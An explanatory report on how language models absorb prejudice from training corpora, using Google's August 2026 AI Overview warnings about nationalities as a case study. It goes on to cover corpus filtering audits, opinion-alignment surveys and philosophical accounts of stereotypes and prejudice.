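# How machine learning absorbs the contents of society, including its prejudices

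## What it means for a machine to learn from a society

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which engineers let a program fit itself to examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. People wrote nearly all the examples used for systems that produce ordinary language, including books, news reports, forum arguments and product reviews. From these texts, the system learns grammar and geography, as well as what people believe about one another, fairly or unfairly. Absorption here means storing such patterns in a model, where they shape its output. An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why it is harder than it looks to tell how much discrimination by machines comes from absorbed prejudice and how much from other causes.

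### The search results of August 2026

Google shows an "AI Overview" above the links on many of its results pages. This is a short text that a language model writes from material across the web. Users can scroll past it but cannot turn it off, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. In August 2026, people noticed that the text changed sharply depending on which nationality they typed.

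The best-known pair is French and comes from a video in which the comedian Alicia C'est Tout typed that she was alone with an Italian, and then that she was alone with an Algerian. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, transcribed both answers for the technology site Next. For the Italian, the Overview recommended enjoying the Italian charm but trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. For the Algerian, the second sentence already gave the police number and another for emergency text messages. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, collected further contrasts for the broadcaster Euronews, including a cup of tea for a Briton but emergency numbers for people of Indian or Pakistani descent.

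Hajdari dates the start of the affair to 23 August, when the comedian's video brought it to a French audience. That date is right for the comparison between Italians and Algerians, but English-speaking users had noticed the pattern by 20 August at the latest. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) appeared in the magazine Futurism that day. Tangermann and Christian credited a Reddit user with the discovery and reproduced it themselves, finding that a search for "I'm alone with an African" brought advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if in danger. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, written on Sunday 23 August, Mitra (2026) says he came across an Instagram post about the Muslim version "last Thursday night", which was also the 20th. Google's public reply,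 by Hajdari's own account, dates from 20 August as well.

The warnings were inconsistent. Hajdari reports that a query about a Haitian produced the remark that nationality makes no difference to being with another person. Mitra, a researcher in information retrieval, could reproduce the warning about a Muslim but got nothing comparable for a Christian or a Hindu, while other users reported warnings for other religions and identities. He thinks the answers almost certainly vary with the place, the time and the user, and that Google may also be drawing at random from several possible outputs. A screenshot therefore proves that an answer was possible but gives very little evidence of how often it came up. Someone would have to send the same sentence many times, changing only the name of the group, to measure the rate.

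Journalists ran small versions of that test on other systems. Saliou tried a range of nationalities and ethnic groups on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three leaned, to varying degrees, towards the Western nationalities she tried and against several African ones, and all three presented *gitans*, a French word for Romani people, as dangerous. (Lisa Imperatrice ran a similar comparison for another French site in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* (2026).) Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, Hajdari notes, so Next had to turn it into a question for the other two. This change in input makes the differences of degree between the chatbots hard to interpret. Their shared direction is more informative, since three companies built them separately.

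Google quickly agreed in a post on X that the results were not what they should be. It promised improvements and added that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group", according to Islam Channel's *"I am alone with a Muslim"*, which quotes the post at some length. Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, repeats that explanation and adds that the nationality queries turned neutral after Futurism contacted Google, although a query about someone from Virginia Beach, an American seaside city, still produced the warning. Hajdari reports that in HuffPost's tests, by 26 August, the original prompts produced generic replies or requests for more context. The reply to the query about a Muslim now said that being alone with a Muslim is completely normal and safe, and mentioned the controversy.

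Google appears not to have published a fuller account of the cause, so it can only be inferred. There are three possible causes, and more than one may have contributed.

Most commentators explained the answers by pointing to the training text. Hajdari cites experts on AI bias who say that a model is liable to reproduce a stereotype (a widely shared association of a group with a trait) once it recurs often enough in the text the model learned from. The agreement between three companies' chatbots fits this explanation, because the companies all train on large amounts of the same public web. The Haitian answer fits less well, because American politicians had spread a notorious rumour about Haitian immigrants in 2024, and a model that simply repeated the web would be unlikely to have spared them.

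Another possible explanation is the web pages that Google's system retrieved for each query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* describes another case, in which Google blamed a website for an AI Overview about race. The corrected answer about Muslims also suggests retrieval, because it mentioned a controversy only days old. Unless someone at Google wrote that line by hand, it most likely came from freshly retrieved pages. Retrieval can therefore shape these answers, but whether it shaped the bad ones is unknown, and a chatbot can produce the same lean without searching the web.

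The remaining possible explanation is safety tuning, the extra training and filters meant to make a system respond well to people in danger. Google's remark about the word "alone" supports this explanation, as does the Virginia Beach case, which involves no ethnic stereotype. A flag that reacts to "alone" may have been triggered by both queries, since the Italian answer also included an aside about feeling unsafe. But the flag cannot explain why the query about an Italian brought charm with a caution while the query about an Algerian brought the police number. Something that varies with nationality must have caused that difference, and the training text and the retrieved pages are the obvious places to look. It seems most likely that the flag prompted a safety message and an absorbed association determined how alarming it was, but nobody outside Google can check this.

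### From a corpus to a chatbot

The candidates correspond to different stages in the making of such a system.

A *corpus* is the body of text, images or records that engineers use to train a model. For a large language model, it contains trillions of words, most of them from the web. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The model is a long calculation that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every possible next token. The result depends on the model's *parameters*, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, these numbers are random, so the predictions are useless.

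*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training, and it repeats one step an enormous number of times. The program takes a stretch of the corpus and computes the model's probabilities for the next token. It compares them with the token that really comes next, works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to make that token more probable, and shifts every parameter slightly that way. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss:

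L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ is all the model's parameters, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the ones before it. The sum runs over the corpus. The amount each token adds to the loss ranges from almost nothing, when the model confidently predicted it, to a great deal, when the model confidently predicted something else.

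Suppose a corpus contains the words "the plumber put down" a hundred times, followed by "his" ninety times and "her" ten times. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 when predicting the pronoun, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "his" 0.9 and "her" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, the lowest possible for these sentences. Because pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce loss, it moves the predictions away from an even split and towards the gender proportions in the text.

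Most plumbers are men, so part of the ninety reflects the labour market. Another part may reflect writers who picture a man whenever they picture a plumber. The loss does not distinguish between the two. Similarly, a model must store a fact to predict well what follows "the capital of Algeria is", and it must store what commenters tend to write to predict well what follows "Algerians are" in the comment section of a newspaper with an angry tone. If the corpus also contains people who object to those comments, the model learns to predict their objections too. It can then continue the text of a bigot or of the bigot's critic, depending on what came before.

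A system that learns language from people also learns what people say about each other, because their opinions are part of the text. Companies do remove whole documents from the corpus, but much of what a society believes about its groups is expressed in ordinary sentences, through who appears as a doctor, who appears as a suspect, and whose nationality is mentioned at all. Engineers also can't simply delete what the finished model has learned about Algerians, for example, because such associations are usually spread across many parameters that serve other purposes as well.

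Engineers call the model at this point a *base model*. It continues text and has not been trained to be helpful. Given the sentence "I'm alone with an Algerian", it might continue with a love story, a thriller or a travel forum post, each about as likely as it would be in the training text.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. People write example answers, and engineers train the model further on them. People also compare alternative answers and mark the better one, and another round of training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. Companies now use other models, prompted with written principles, for part of this rating. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and leaves most of what the model has absorbed in place. It mainly changes which parts of that material appear in the model's answers, and in response to which prompts.

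Safety tuning can also interact with what the model absorbed in pretraining in ways that nobody planned. Suppose that raters reward an answer with emergency numbers whenever a user sounds afraid. The model then needs a way to detect which sentences sound afraid, and this comes largely from pretraining. If words about fear appear more often near "Algerian" than near "Italian" in the corpus, a well-meant safety rule will lead to different replies to the two queries in the French example, even though no rater expressed a view about Algerians. Google has not confirmed that anything like this happened, but the example shows that the training text and the safety tuning could both contribute to the difference.

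### Where the idea comes from

The idea that computers can carry a society's prejudices is older than language models. Its classic statement is Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which calls a computer system biased when it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. This social sense of bias differs from the statistical sense, a systematic error in an estimate, because an accurate estimate can still help to treat a group unfairly.

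Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias in computer systems by its source. *Preexisting bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. It may enter through one person, such as a client who writes a racial preference into the specification of a loan program, or through the wider culture, as when educational software appeals more to boys than to girls although nobody intended it. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology. For example, a flight-booking screen has room for only a few options, so a ranking method that keeps putting one airline's flights on the first screen favours that airline. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a cash machine that relies on written instructions, installed in a neighbourhood where most people cannot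 read.

In the August incident, a safety flag reacted to a single word. This was a technical fault, and it would have annoyed everyone equally if preexisting bias had not determined who got the alarming version.

In 1996 preexisting bias reached a program mainly through the people who specified and wrote it. With machine learning, a program can also pick up bias from data, without anyone writing it in. This became hard to ignore in 2016 and 2017, when Bolukbasi and colleagues, and then Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, showed that programs that had learned word meanings only from large collections of text had also learned common stereotypes. Also in 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica published an analysis arguing that a risk score used in criminal courts was biased against Black defendants. Scattered concern about bias grew into a research field, which has had its own annual conference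 on fairness, accountability and transparency since 2018.

Those early findings suggest two routes from a society into a model. The first is text written by people who were telling stories, reporting crimes or arguing with strangers, hardly any of whom meant to teach a machine about anybody. The second is human judgements: the labels that workers attach to images and comments, the past decisions of employers, doctors and courts, and the ratings that steer post-training. Training treats these judgements as the correct answers. A hiring model that learns from ten years of a firm's choices has no other standard of a good applicant, so if the firm passed over qualified women, rejecting them counts as correct.

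## Which parts of a plural society reach the training data

A belief reaches a model through text only if somebody wrote it down, published it where a web crawler could find it, and used a style that the corpus builders' filters let through. Each condition favours some people over others, so when people disagree, the share of the corpus that expresses a view can differ widely from the share of people who hold it.

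### Pluralism as such and reasonable pluralism

People in a plural society have lasting disagreements about religion, morality and politics. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished two facts about such societies. *Pluralism as such* covers every view people hold, including those based on ignorance, self-interest or hatred. *Reasonable pluralism* covers only the disagreement that remains among people who reason freely and accept fair terms of cooperation.

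"Reasonable" is a technical word here. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls calls citizens reasonable when they view one another as free and equal, offer each other fair terms, and keep to those terms even against their own interests, provided that others do too. Whoever proposes the terms must also think it at least reasonable for free and equal people to accept them. Slavery and denying women the vote fail this test, but a strict religious doctrine can pass it as long as it accepts constitutional democracy. An atheist can think such a doctrine entirely false and still consider its followers reasonable.

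Rawls attributes continuing disagreement among reasonable people to what he calls the burdens of judgment. *Reasonable pluralism* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) names complicated evidence, competing values and vague concepts among these burdens, and prejudice is not one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly all philosophers in this tradition assume there is deep disagreement that does not simply come from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest, although Rawls's account of it has many critics.

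Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether the state should pay for religious schools, and a third thinks that one ethnic group should lose the vote. Pluralism as such includes all three opinions, but reasonable pluralism excludes the third.

Rawls's distinction is hard to apply to web pages. He applied public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and expressly excluded the media and the "background culture" of clubs, churches and universities. A web corpus consists almost entirely of background culture. In *Fractured Pluralism*, Cíbik and Hardoš (2025) also object that Rawls pictures citizens as holders of worked-out doctrines, while most political disagreement runs on intuitions, feelings and "vibes". We can ask whether a doctrine accepts equal citizenship, but it is much less clear how to apply that test to a sneer in a comment thread.

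The distinction still helps to describe a corpus. A scraped corpus is a sample of pluralism as such, and a distorted one. Nothing in pretraining picks out the reasonable part of it, because the loss treats an argument about school funding and a call for disenfranchisement alike. (Whether a model ought to represent all these views is a separate question, which comes up near the end of the report.)

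### From a population to a corpus

The selection starts with internet access, because people who are offline put nothing on the web themselves, though others may write about them. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were offline. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, point out that internet data over-represent the young and the inhabitants of developed countries. They call this *representational bias*, a gap between the world and the part of it that exists in digital form. They also give less obvious causes, such as the loss of Gestapo records, which Nazi officials burned at the end of the Second World War and which can therefore never be digitised. *Historical bias* is real inequality that the data record correctly, such as the fact that many countries have never had a woman as president, so even a perfectly representative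 corpus would contain it.

Most people online read far more than they write. In *Bias on the Web* (2018), Ricardo Baeza-Yates reported that 2% of the active users in a 2011 Twitter data set wrote half of the posts, and that about 2,000 editors wrote the first versions of half the articles in the English Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) draws on his work to conclude that an active minority produces most web content, and that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are overrepresented in that minority.

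Most developers of language models use some version of Common Crawl, a free, non-profit archive of web pages. Its crawler does not reach private messages, most pages behind a login, or anything that people only say aloud. Site owners can also block crawlers, and many have begun to. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year owners had closed to crawlers at least 5% of the text in C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl, and at least 28% of its most actively maintained sources. If edited newspapers block crawlers while comment sections remain open to them, the mixture of views in the next corpus will change even if people's views have not.

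A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so corpus builders throw much of it away. Some of their filters target harmful text, using either a list of forbidden words or a classifier that scores toxicity. Others target "quality", usually by keeping text that resembles a chosen reference. OpenAI's researchers, for example, trained a classifier to recognise Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, then dropped pages that looked too different. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes OpenWebText as a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A page about farming in Kenya was therefore more likely to be kept if it resembled pages that were popular on Reddit. Another common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a small language model predicts a text, and keeps text similar to that model's training data.

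These steps multiply. The share of a group g in the finished corpus is

share(g) = N(g) · w(g) · c(g) · f(g) / Σ N(h) · w(h) · c(h) · f(h)

where N is the group's share of the population, w the amount its members write per head (people offline count as writing nothing), c the fraction of that text which the crawler collects, and f the fraction which passes the filters. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups h.

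In an invented population, group A makes up 70% and group B 30%. Members of B write half as much per head, and the crawler collects the same proportion of each group's text. For every 70 units of text from A there are 15 from B, so B's share falls to 17.6%. The filter then keeps 90% of A's text and 60% of B's, which leaves 63 units against 9 and reduces B's share of the corpus to 12.5%. Neither the difference in writing nor the filter looks very dramatic alone, but together they divide the ratio of B to A by three, from 3:7 to 1:7.

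The same arithmetic applies to opinions. If 5% of people are hostile to group B and each writes ten times as much about it as each other person does, they produce just over a third of all the text about B. This may matter more for prejudice than the under-representation of B's own members, since the people with the strongest feelings about a group have the most reason to write about it.

### What audits of corpora and filters found

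Researchers can check parts of this chain when a corpus is public. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge and colleagues, examined C4 and became the model for later audits. About half of the pages whose servers they located were hosted in the United States. India, with the second-largest number of English speakers, accounted for 3.4%. C4's builders had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list and compared the two versions. The list had removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 6.2% of those it labelled as White American English. It had also removed a disproportionate share of pages mentioning gay or lesbian people, many of which contained nothing sexual or offensive.

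Gururangan and colleagues' *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) used a copy of the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 to score articles from the newspapers of some 1,400 American high schools. The comparison was fairly clean because the writers were of similar age and covered similar subjects. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The filter's scores also did not correspond to factual reliability or literary prizes.

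For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues gathered 10.3 million web pages on which people or organisations describe themselves, extracted the stated occupations, interests and places, and applied ten filters to the sites. Some of the quality filters in effect selected by topic. Filters meant only to keep English pages wrongly excluded some English pages from certain parts of the world.

Newer corpora do not look much better by this measure. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public corpora, including recent ones such as FineWeb, for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text of high educational value. They also repeated the test of C4's word list. From their counts, the list removed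 about 37% of the documents classed as African American Language, compared with 8% of all documents.

The percentages are open to some doubt, though. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check a sample from C4, and the speakers confirmed features of the dialect in only 23 to 45% of the texts. The share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so part of their 42% may reflect the removal of spam and song lyrics rather than of anybody's speech. The direction of the effect still holds, because a separate tool that looks for grammatical constructions (such as the "be" in "he be driving") showed that the word list had made every one of the dialect's features rarer.

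Even the texts in C4 that do contain the dialect give a distorted picture of its speakers. Of the texts in which the annotators recognised the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and some came from corporate social media accounts trying to sound current. At least 12% of the documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no better than chance on that question, so the figure is unreliable.

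Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources distorts training data more than filtering does. They ran 16 automated filters over web text and found that 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to mainstream English. But most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than lyrics or tweets, and such transcripts are rare on the web.

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 100,000 English documents, and matched the people mentioned to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and origin. Before any filtering, two thirds of the mentions were of Western men. The word list used for C4 then removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, largely because it flags pornography. This lowered Western women's share of all mentions only from 17.3% to about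 17.0%. The quality filters removed far more text and more mentions of men. Filtering by resemblance to OpenWebText raised women's share from 21% to about 25%. The method can only count people notable enough for Wikipedia, which has its own excess of Western men, so the two-thirds figure reflects Wikipedia as well as the web.

The audits suggest that filters can greatly reduce how much of a way of speaking reaches the training data. They have much less effect on the balance of who gets mentioned, which is already lopsided before filtering. The audits do not directly cover the newest commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that developers used to publish their filters but now mostly do not. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, describes filtering in a few general sentences. Outsiders can audit public imitations of commercial corpora, but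 they don't know how closely these match the originals.

### What people don't write down

Even a corpus that included everybody in the right proportions would misdescribe their lives, because people write about what seems worth writing about. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. In a large collection of web text that Gordon and Van Durme examined in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), the word "murdered" appeared about seven times as often as "blinked". People know that blinking is far more common than murder, but a program that learned about the world only by counting words would have no information to show this.

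Larger models partly overcome reporting bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi found that pretrained models estimated the plausibility of common but unmentioned events better than raw counts would allow, because they generalise from related text, but also overestimated very rare events. Those models were small by today's standards, so the size of the effect is probably out of date.

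Reporting bias about social groups comes mainly from writers' choices about when to mention group membership. Suppose immigrants and natives commit burglary at the same rate, but newspapers state the burglar's origin in 80% of the cases involving immigrants and 10% of the others. Per head, the papers will then link immigrants with burglary eight times as often as natives, even if every article is true. Writers do the same with occupations when they add "male" to "nurse" but not to "engineer". This is one way the search queries of August 2026 could have turned up an alarming association with "Algerian" in mostly factual text, though nobody has shown that this happened.

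### Whose opinions models match

An audit of a corpus shows what a model was trained on. Researchers can also ask the trained model survey questions and see which people's answers its own resemble.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine language models and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. It compared these probabilities with the distribution of real answers, both for the United States as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. This comparison can detect when a model picks the most popular answer but underrepresents the minority, as when the public splits 60 to 40 and the model puts 99% on the majority answer. The typical gap between a model and the American public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. People over 65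 and widowed people were among the groups the models matched worst.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many countries with a set of 2,556 questions called GlobalOpinionQA. By default, the tested model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told the model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes relied on crude stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Stereotypes can also change with the language of the prompt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with survey data from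 107 countries and territories and found that the answers of all five were close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

More recent work has studied how much opinions vary rather than the average opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they would like from a chatbot, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 current models.

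Post-training, as well as the corpus, affects whose opinions a model expresses. Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and better-off respondents, while the base models were closer to people with lower incomes. Both kinds of model had learned from much the same corpus, so the difference came from post-training. Post-training probably also explains much of the narrow range that Zhang and colleagues report, because it pulls models towards the answers that raters prefer.

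Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cíbik and Hardoš recall that in the 1980s about 65% of Americans favoured more assistance to the poor, while 80% opposed more spending on "welfare", which is nearly the same thing. If one word can change a population's answers that much, it can also change the measured distance between that population and a model. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that a model forced to choose from a list may give a substantially different answer when it can reply freely. The survey results are good evidence of a general lean towards rich Western countries, since several methods agree on it, but they are poor evidence that a model "holds" a given opinion.

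Surveys also don't measure how a model portrays people when it writes in their voice. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared transcripts of real interviews with Black Americans to imitations written by three smaller models. Human speakers used "ain't" in 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Google's Gemma 2 used it in 254 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. Dunlap and McCoy read a random selection of the imitations and repeatedly found absent fathers, dangerous streets and basketball as a way out, along with some pride in Black history. They did not trace any of these patterns to training data. The patterns are roughly what one would expect from a corpus with so many lyrics and so little conversation, but instructions to play a role can also invite caricature.

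### Whether a corpus mirrors society

*Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020) argues that every dataset about people follows some world-view, and rejects the common defence that a biased model's data merely mirror society. The claim may be a little strong for a web crawl, since nobody chose most of its contents in any detail. Jo and Gebru draw what seems a more exact contrast between archivists, who select material according to a written mission, and most builders of machine-learning corpora, who take whatever is there. That is also a policy, but its results come from thousands of unrelated causes and need not reflect a single outlook.

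Training data may not mirror how common each view is in a society. For example, a corpus could contain a racist tract and a refutation of the same length, even if only one person in fifty believed the tract.

The corpus gives half its space to what 2% of people believe, so it is a poor guide to how common each view is. The refutation exists only because the tract does, and the many people who never took the idea seriously wrote nothing about it. If the tract states its main claim ten times and the refutation quotes it five times to rebut it, a program that only counts which words appear near the group's name will count the claim fifteen times, including the five in the refutation.

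A modern language model predicts from context, so it can distinguish the two documents and continue either. But the corpus gives it no sign that one author accepts fellow citizens as equals and the other author does not.

Filters don't reliably separate text that endorses a prejudice from text that condemns it. A word list checks vocabulary, which a racist tract and a history of racism can share. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, "slave" was among the terms that most often triggered one hate-speech list, and a history of abolition can hardly avoid the word. A quality filter responds to style, so it would favour a tract written like an encyclopedia over a furious reply on a forum. In the same samples, the filter trained on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. Professionally edited text can be prejudiced too. Jo and Gebru reproduce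 a LIFE magazine article from December 1941, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, that taught readers to tell Japanese from Chinese people by their faces. A filter that tests for resemblance to reputable writing would be unlikely to reject it, because LIFE was a respected magazine with professional editors.

The claim that a model mirrors society therefore holds only in a weak form. A corpus is good evidence of what some people wrote and which associations circulated among them, but it does not show how many people believed what they read, still less which beliefs could survive an argument among equals. The defence that a model "only reflects society" depends on the stronger form of the claim, which the audits count against.

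### Whether more data would help

Collecting more text in the same way does not change each group's share of it, because corpus size cancels out in the formula above. If engineers crawl ten times as much of the same web with the same filters, group B still has 12.5% of the text. Counts by Deas and colleagues support this. FineWeb has 48.6 billion documents, about six thousand times as many as OpenWebText's 8 million, but the classifier found African American Language in about 0.03% of each.

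Absolute amounts still matter for some purposes. By the same counts, OpenWebText contains fewer than 3,000 documents classed as African American Language, while FineWeb should contain more than ten million. Even if most of those are misclassified, a model can learn far more about the dialect from the rest. A larger dataset can therefore make a model better at understanding a minority without making that minority more prominent in what the model writes by default. This may suit some users. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered them in mainstream English, though presumably those users would still like the chatbot to understand them.

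Engineers can change these proportions only by changing how they select and weight texts, and those choices do affect the bias that researchers measure in a model. In the invented example, counting every text by group B three times would restore its share to exactly 30%. But this would triple the output of the members of B who already write, and they are not a random sample of B, just as Twitter's busiest 2% are not a random sample of its users. If a tenth of B's members wrote half of its text, they would still account for half of it afterwards. Tripling the African American Language in C4 would also triple the lyrics and the corporate slang.

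Collecting new text from the people who are missing avoids that difficulty but creates others. Leavy and colleagues warn that the wish for balanced datasets has already led to unethical data gathering, and they quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to be "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society. Deas and colleagues add that collecting a community's language without its consent can expose private information and spread new misrepresentations. Both groups want the speakers to help choose the material. Jo and Gebru point to archives as a precedent. Archivists long kept mainly the papers of governments and elites, and they began to record other lives in earnest only after the social history of the 1960s led them to seek out such records.

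## Stereotype, prejudice and obscurantist belief

Training text links social groups with traits in many ways. A story in which the nurse is a woman differs from a claim that one nationality is born criminal, though people often call both "bias", and a remedy for one may have no effect on the other.

### Definitions

A *stereotype* is a widely shared association between a social group and a trait, applied to people because they belong to the group. A patient who is told that the nurse is on the way and expects a woman is using a stereotype. The expectation is usually right and involves no dislike.

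A *prejudice* is an unwarranted negative attitude or belief about a group that resists correction by evidence. A landlord is prejudiced if he turns away Romani applicants because he thinks Roma steal, and dismisses every honest Romani tenant he has had as an exception. In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, the American philosopher Lawrence Blum (2004) distinguishes stereotyping from prejudice because people can stereotype Asians as good at maths, or even Poles as stupid, without feeling anything against them.

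A *social bias* is a systematic difference in how a system portrays or treats social groups. For example, a chatbot might write warmer references for men than for women with the same record. A *statistical bias* is a systematic error in an estimate. It can affect all groups equally, as when a bathroom scale adds a kilogram to everyone's weight. An insurer's model can predict young men's accident costs without systematic error and still set higher premiums for them than for young women. This is a social bias without a statistical one, and it may or may not be unfair.

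### Whether a stereotype has to be false

Blum uses the word "stereotype" only for generalisations that are false or misleading and that people hold rigidly. Someone who thinks Jews are stingy may fail to notice a generous Jew, interpret the generosity as something else, or admit an exception but keep the rule. They may also accept the evidence while the generous person is in front of them but later return to the same view. Blum would not call a false belief a stereotype if the person readily gave it up, like a traveller who was taught that people from the American Midwest are unfriendly but drops the idea after going there and finding them much like anyone else.

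Erin Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (2021), argues that stereotypes should not be defined as false. Her main argument is that such a definition has too many counterexamples. In a society that trains girls to be empathetic, "women are empathetic" may well be true, but it is still a stereotype. Her earlier *What is a Stereotype?* (2015) defends a "descriptive view", which leaves moral and intellectual faults out of the definition.

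Beeghly also thinks the narrower definition is politically dangerous. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the United States Supreme Court considered a law that set more conditions for American fathers than for American mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad, outside marriage, to one American parent. Justice Kennedy, in the majority, held that mothers do have a better chance to form a bond with the child, and wrote, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype can hold for many or even most people and still be an impermissible basis for a law. The majority upheld the law, and the son in the case, who had lived in Texas since he was six, lost his claim to citizenship.

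The descriptive definition suits the study of machines better, for a similar reason. It lets a researcher establish that a model associates nurses with women before anyone settles how many nurses are women, and a company can't dismiss the finding by pointing out that most are. Calling something a stereotype in this sense doesn't by itself accuse anyone. However, Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, discusses Beeghly's later book on the subject and observes that under so broad a definition everyone has been stereotyped, which makes it hard to agree whose experience should decide when stereotyping is wrong.

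### Claims about groups that give no number

People usually state stereotypes without quantities, saying "women are emotional" but not how many women or how emotional. Linguists call such sentences *generics*, and the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has shown that whether we accept them depends only loosely on how many members of the group they fit. We accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs.

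Leslie argues in *The original sin of cognition* (2017) that people will accept a generic statement on the basis of very few cases if the trait is dangerous or appalling, and that this helps to explain a class of prejudiced beliefs. A standard example is that people accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", while "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong to them. Jennifer Saul gives the figures as fewer than 1% of mosquitoes and about 70% of books. Danger alone isn't enough. Saul points out that nobody who reads about a fatal explosion of an office chair concludes that office chairs explode, whereas one dramatic attack by a Muslim may lead people to accept "Muslims are terrorists". Leslie's explanation is that people think of Muslims, as they do of mosquitoes, as a kind with a shared nature that disposes its members to the trait, but don't think of office chairs that way.

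The same generic can also mean different things. *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence* (Napolitano, 2023) distinguishes claims about proportions from claims about causes. "Men are bad at talking about their feelings" is probably a claim about most men, and a survey could refute it. Someone who says "Muslims are terrorists" usually knows that most Muslims are not. They believe that the Muslims who are terrorists are terrorists because they are Muslim. Evidence that their terrorism has a different cause counts against this belief, but the number of peaceful Muslims does not.

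A corpus is full of generics, and few of them come with the figures or the causal evidence that would limit them.

### The dispute over accuracy

The psychologist Lee Jussim has made the best-known case that many stereotypes are accurate. His *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012), which Beeghly quotes at length, reviews studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with measurements of those groups. Jussim concludes that beliefs about race, gender, occupations, college majors and other categories are often moderately to highly accurate, though political stereotypes are less so. The Non Sequitur's *Stereotyping* quotes a passage arguing that stereotypes cannot all be false, because researchers have counted almost any belief about almost any group as a stereotype. If "men are taller than women" and "men are no taller than women" both count, one of them must be true.

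Bian and Cimpian reply that Jussim measured the wrong thing. His studies asked people for statistical estimates, but on their account a stereotype is a generic belief, and generic beliefs are only weakly related to statistics. A person might correctly estimate that the share of Muslims who commit terrorism is close to zero and still hold the generic belief that Muslims are terrorists. This reply works only to the extent that stereotypes are generic beliefs. Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, complains that the philosopher Endre Begby simply asserts this, when Jussim finds that at least some stereotypes have a different structure.

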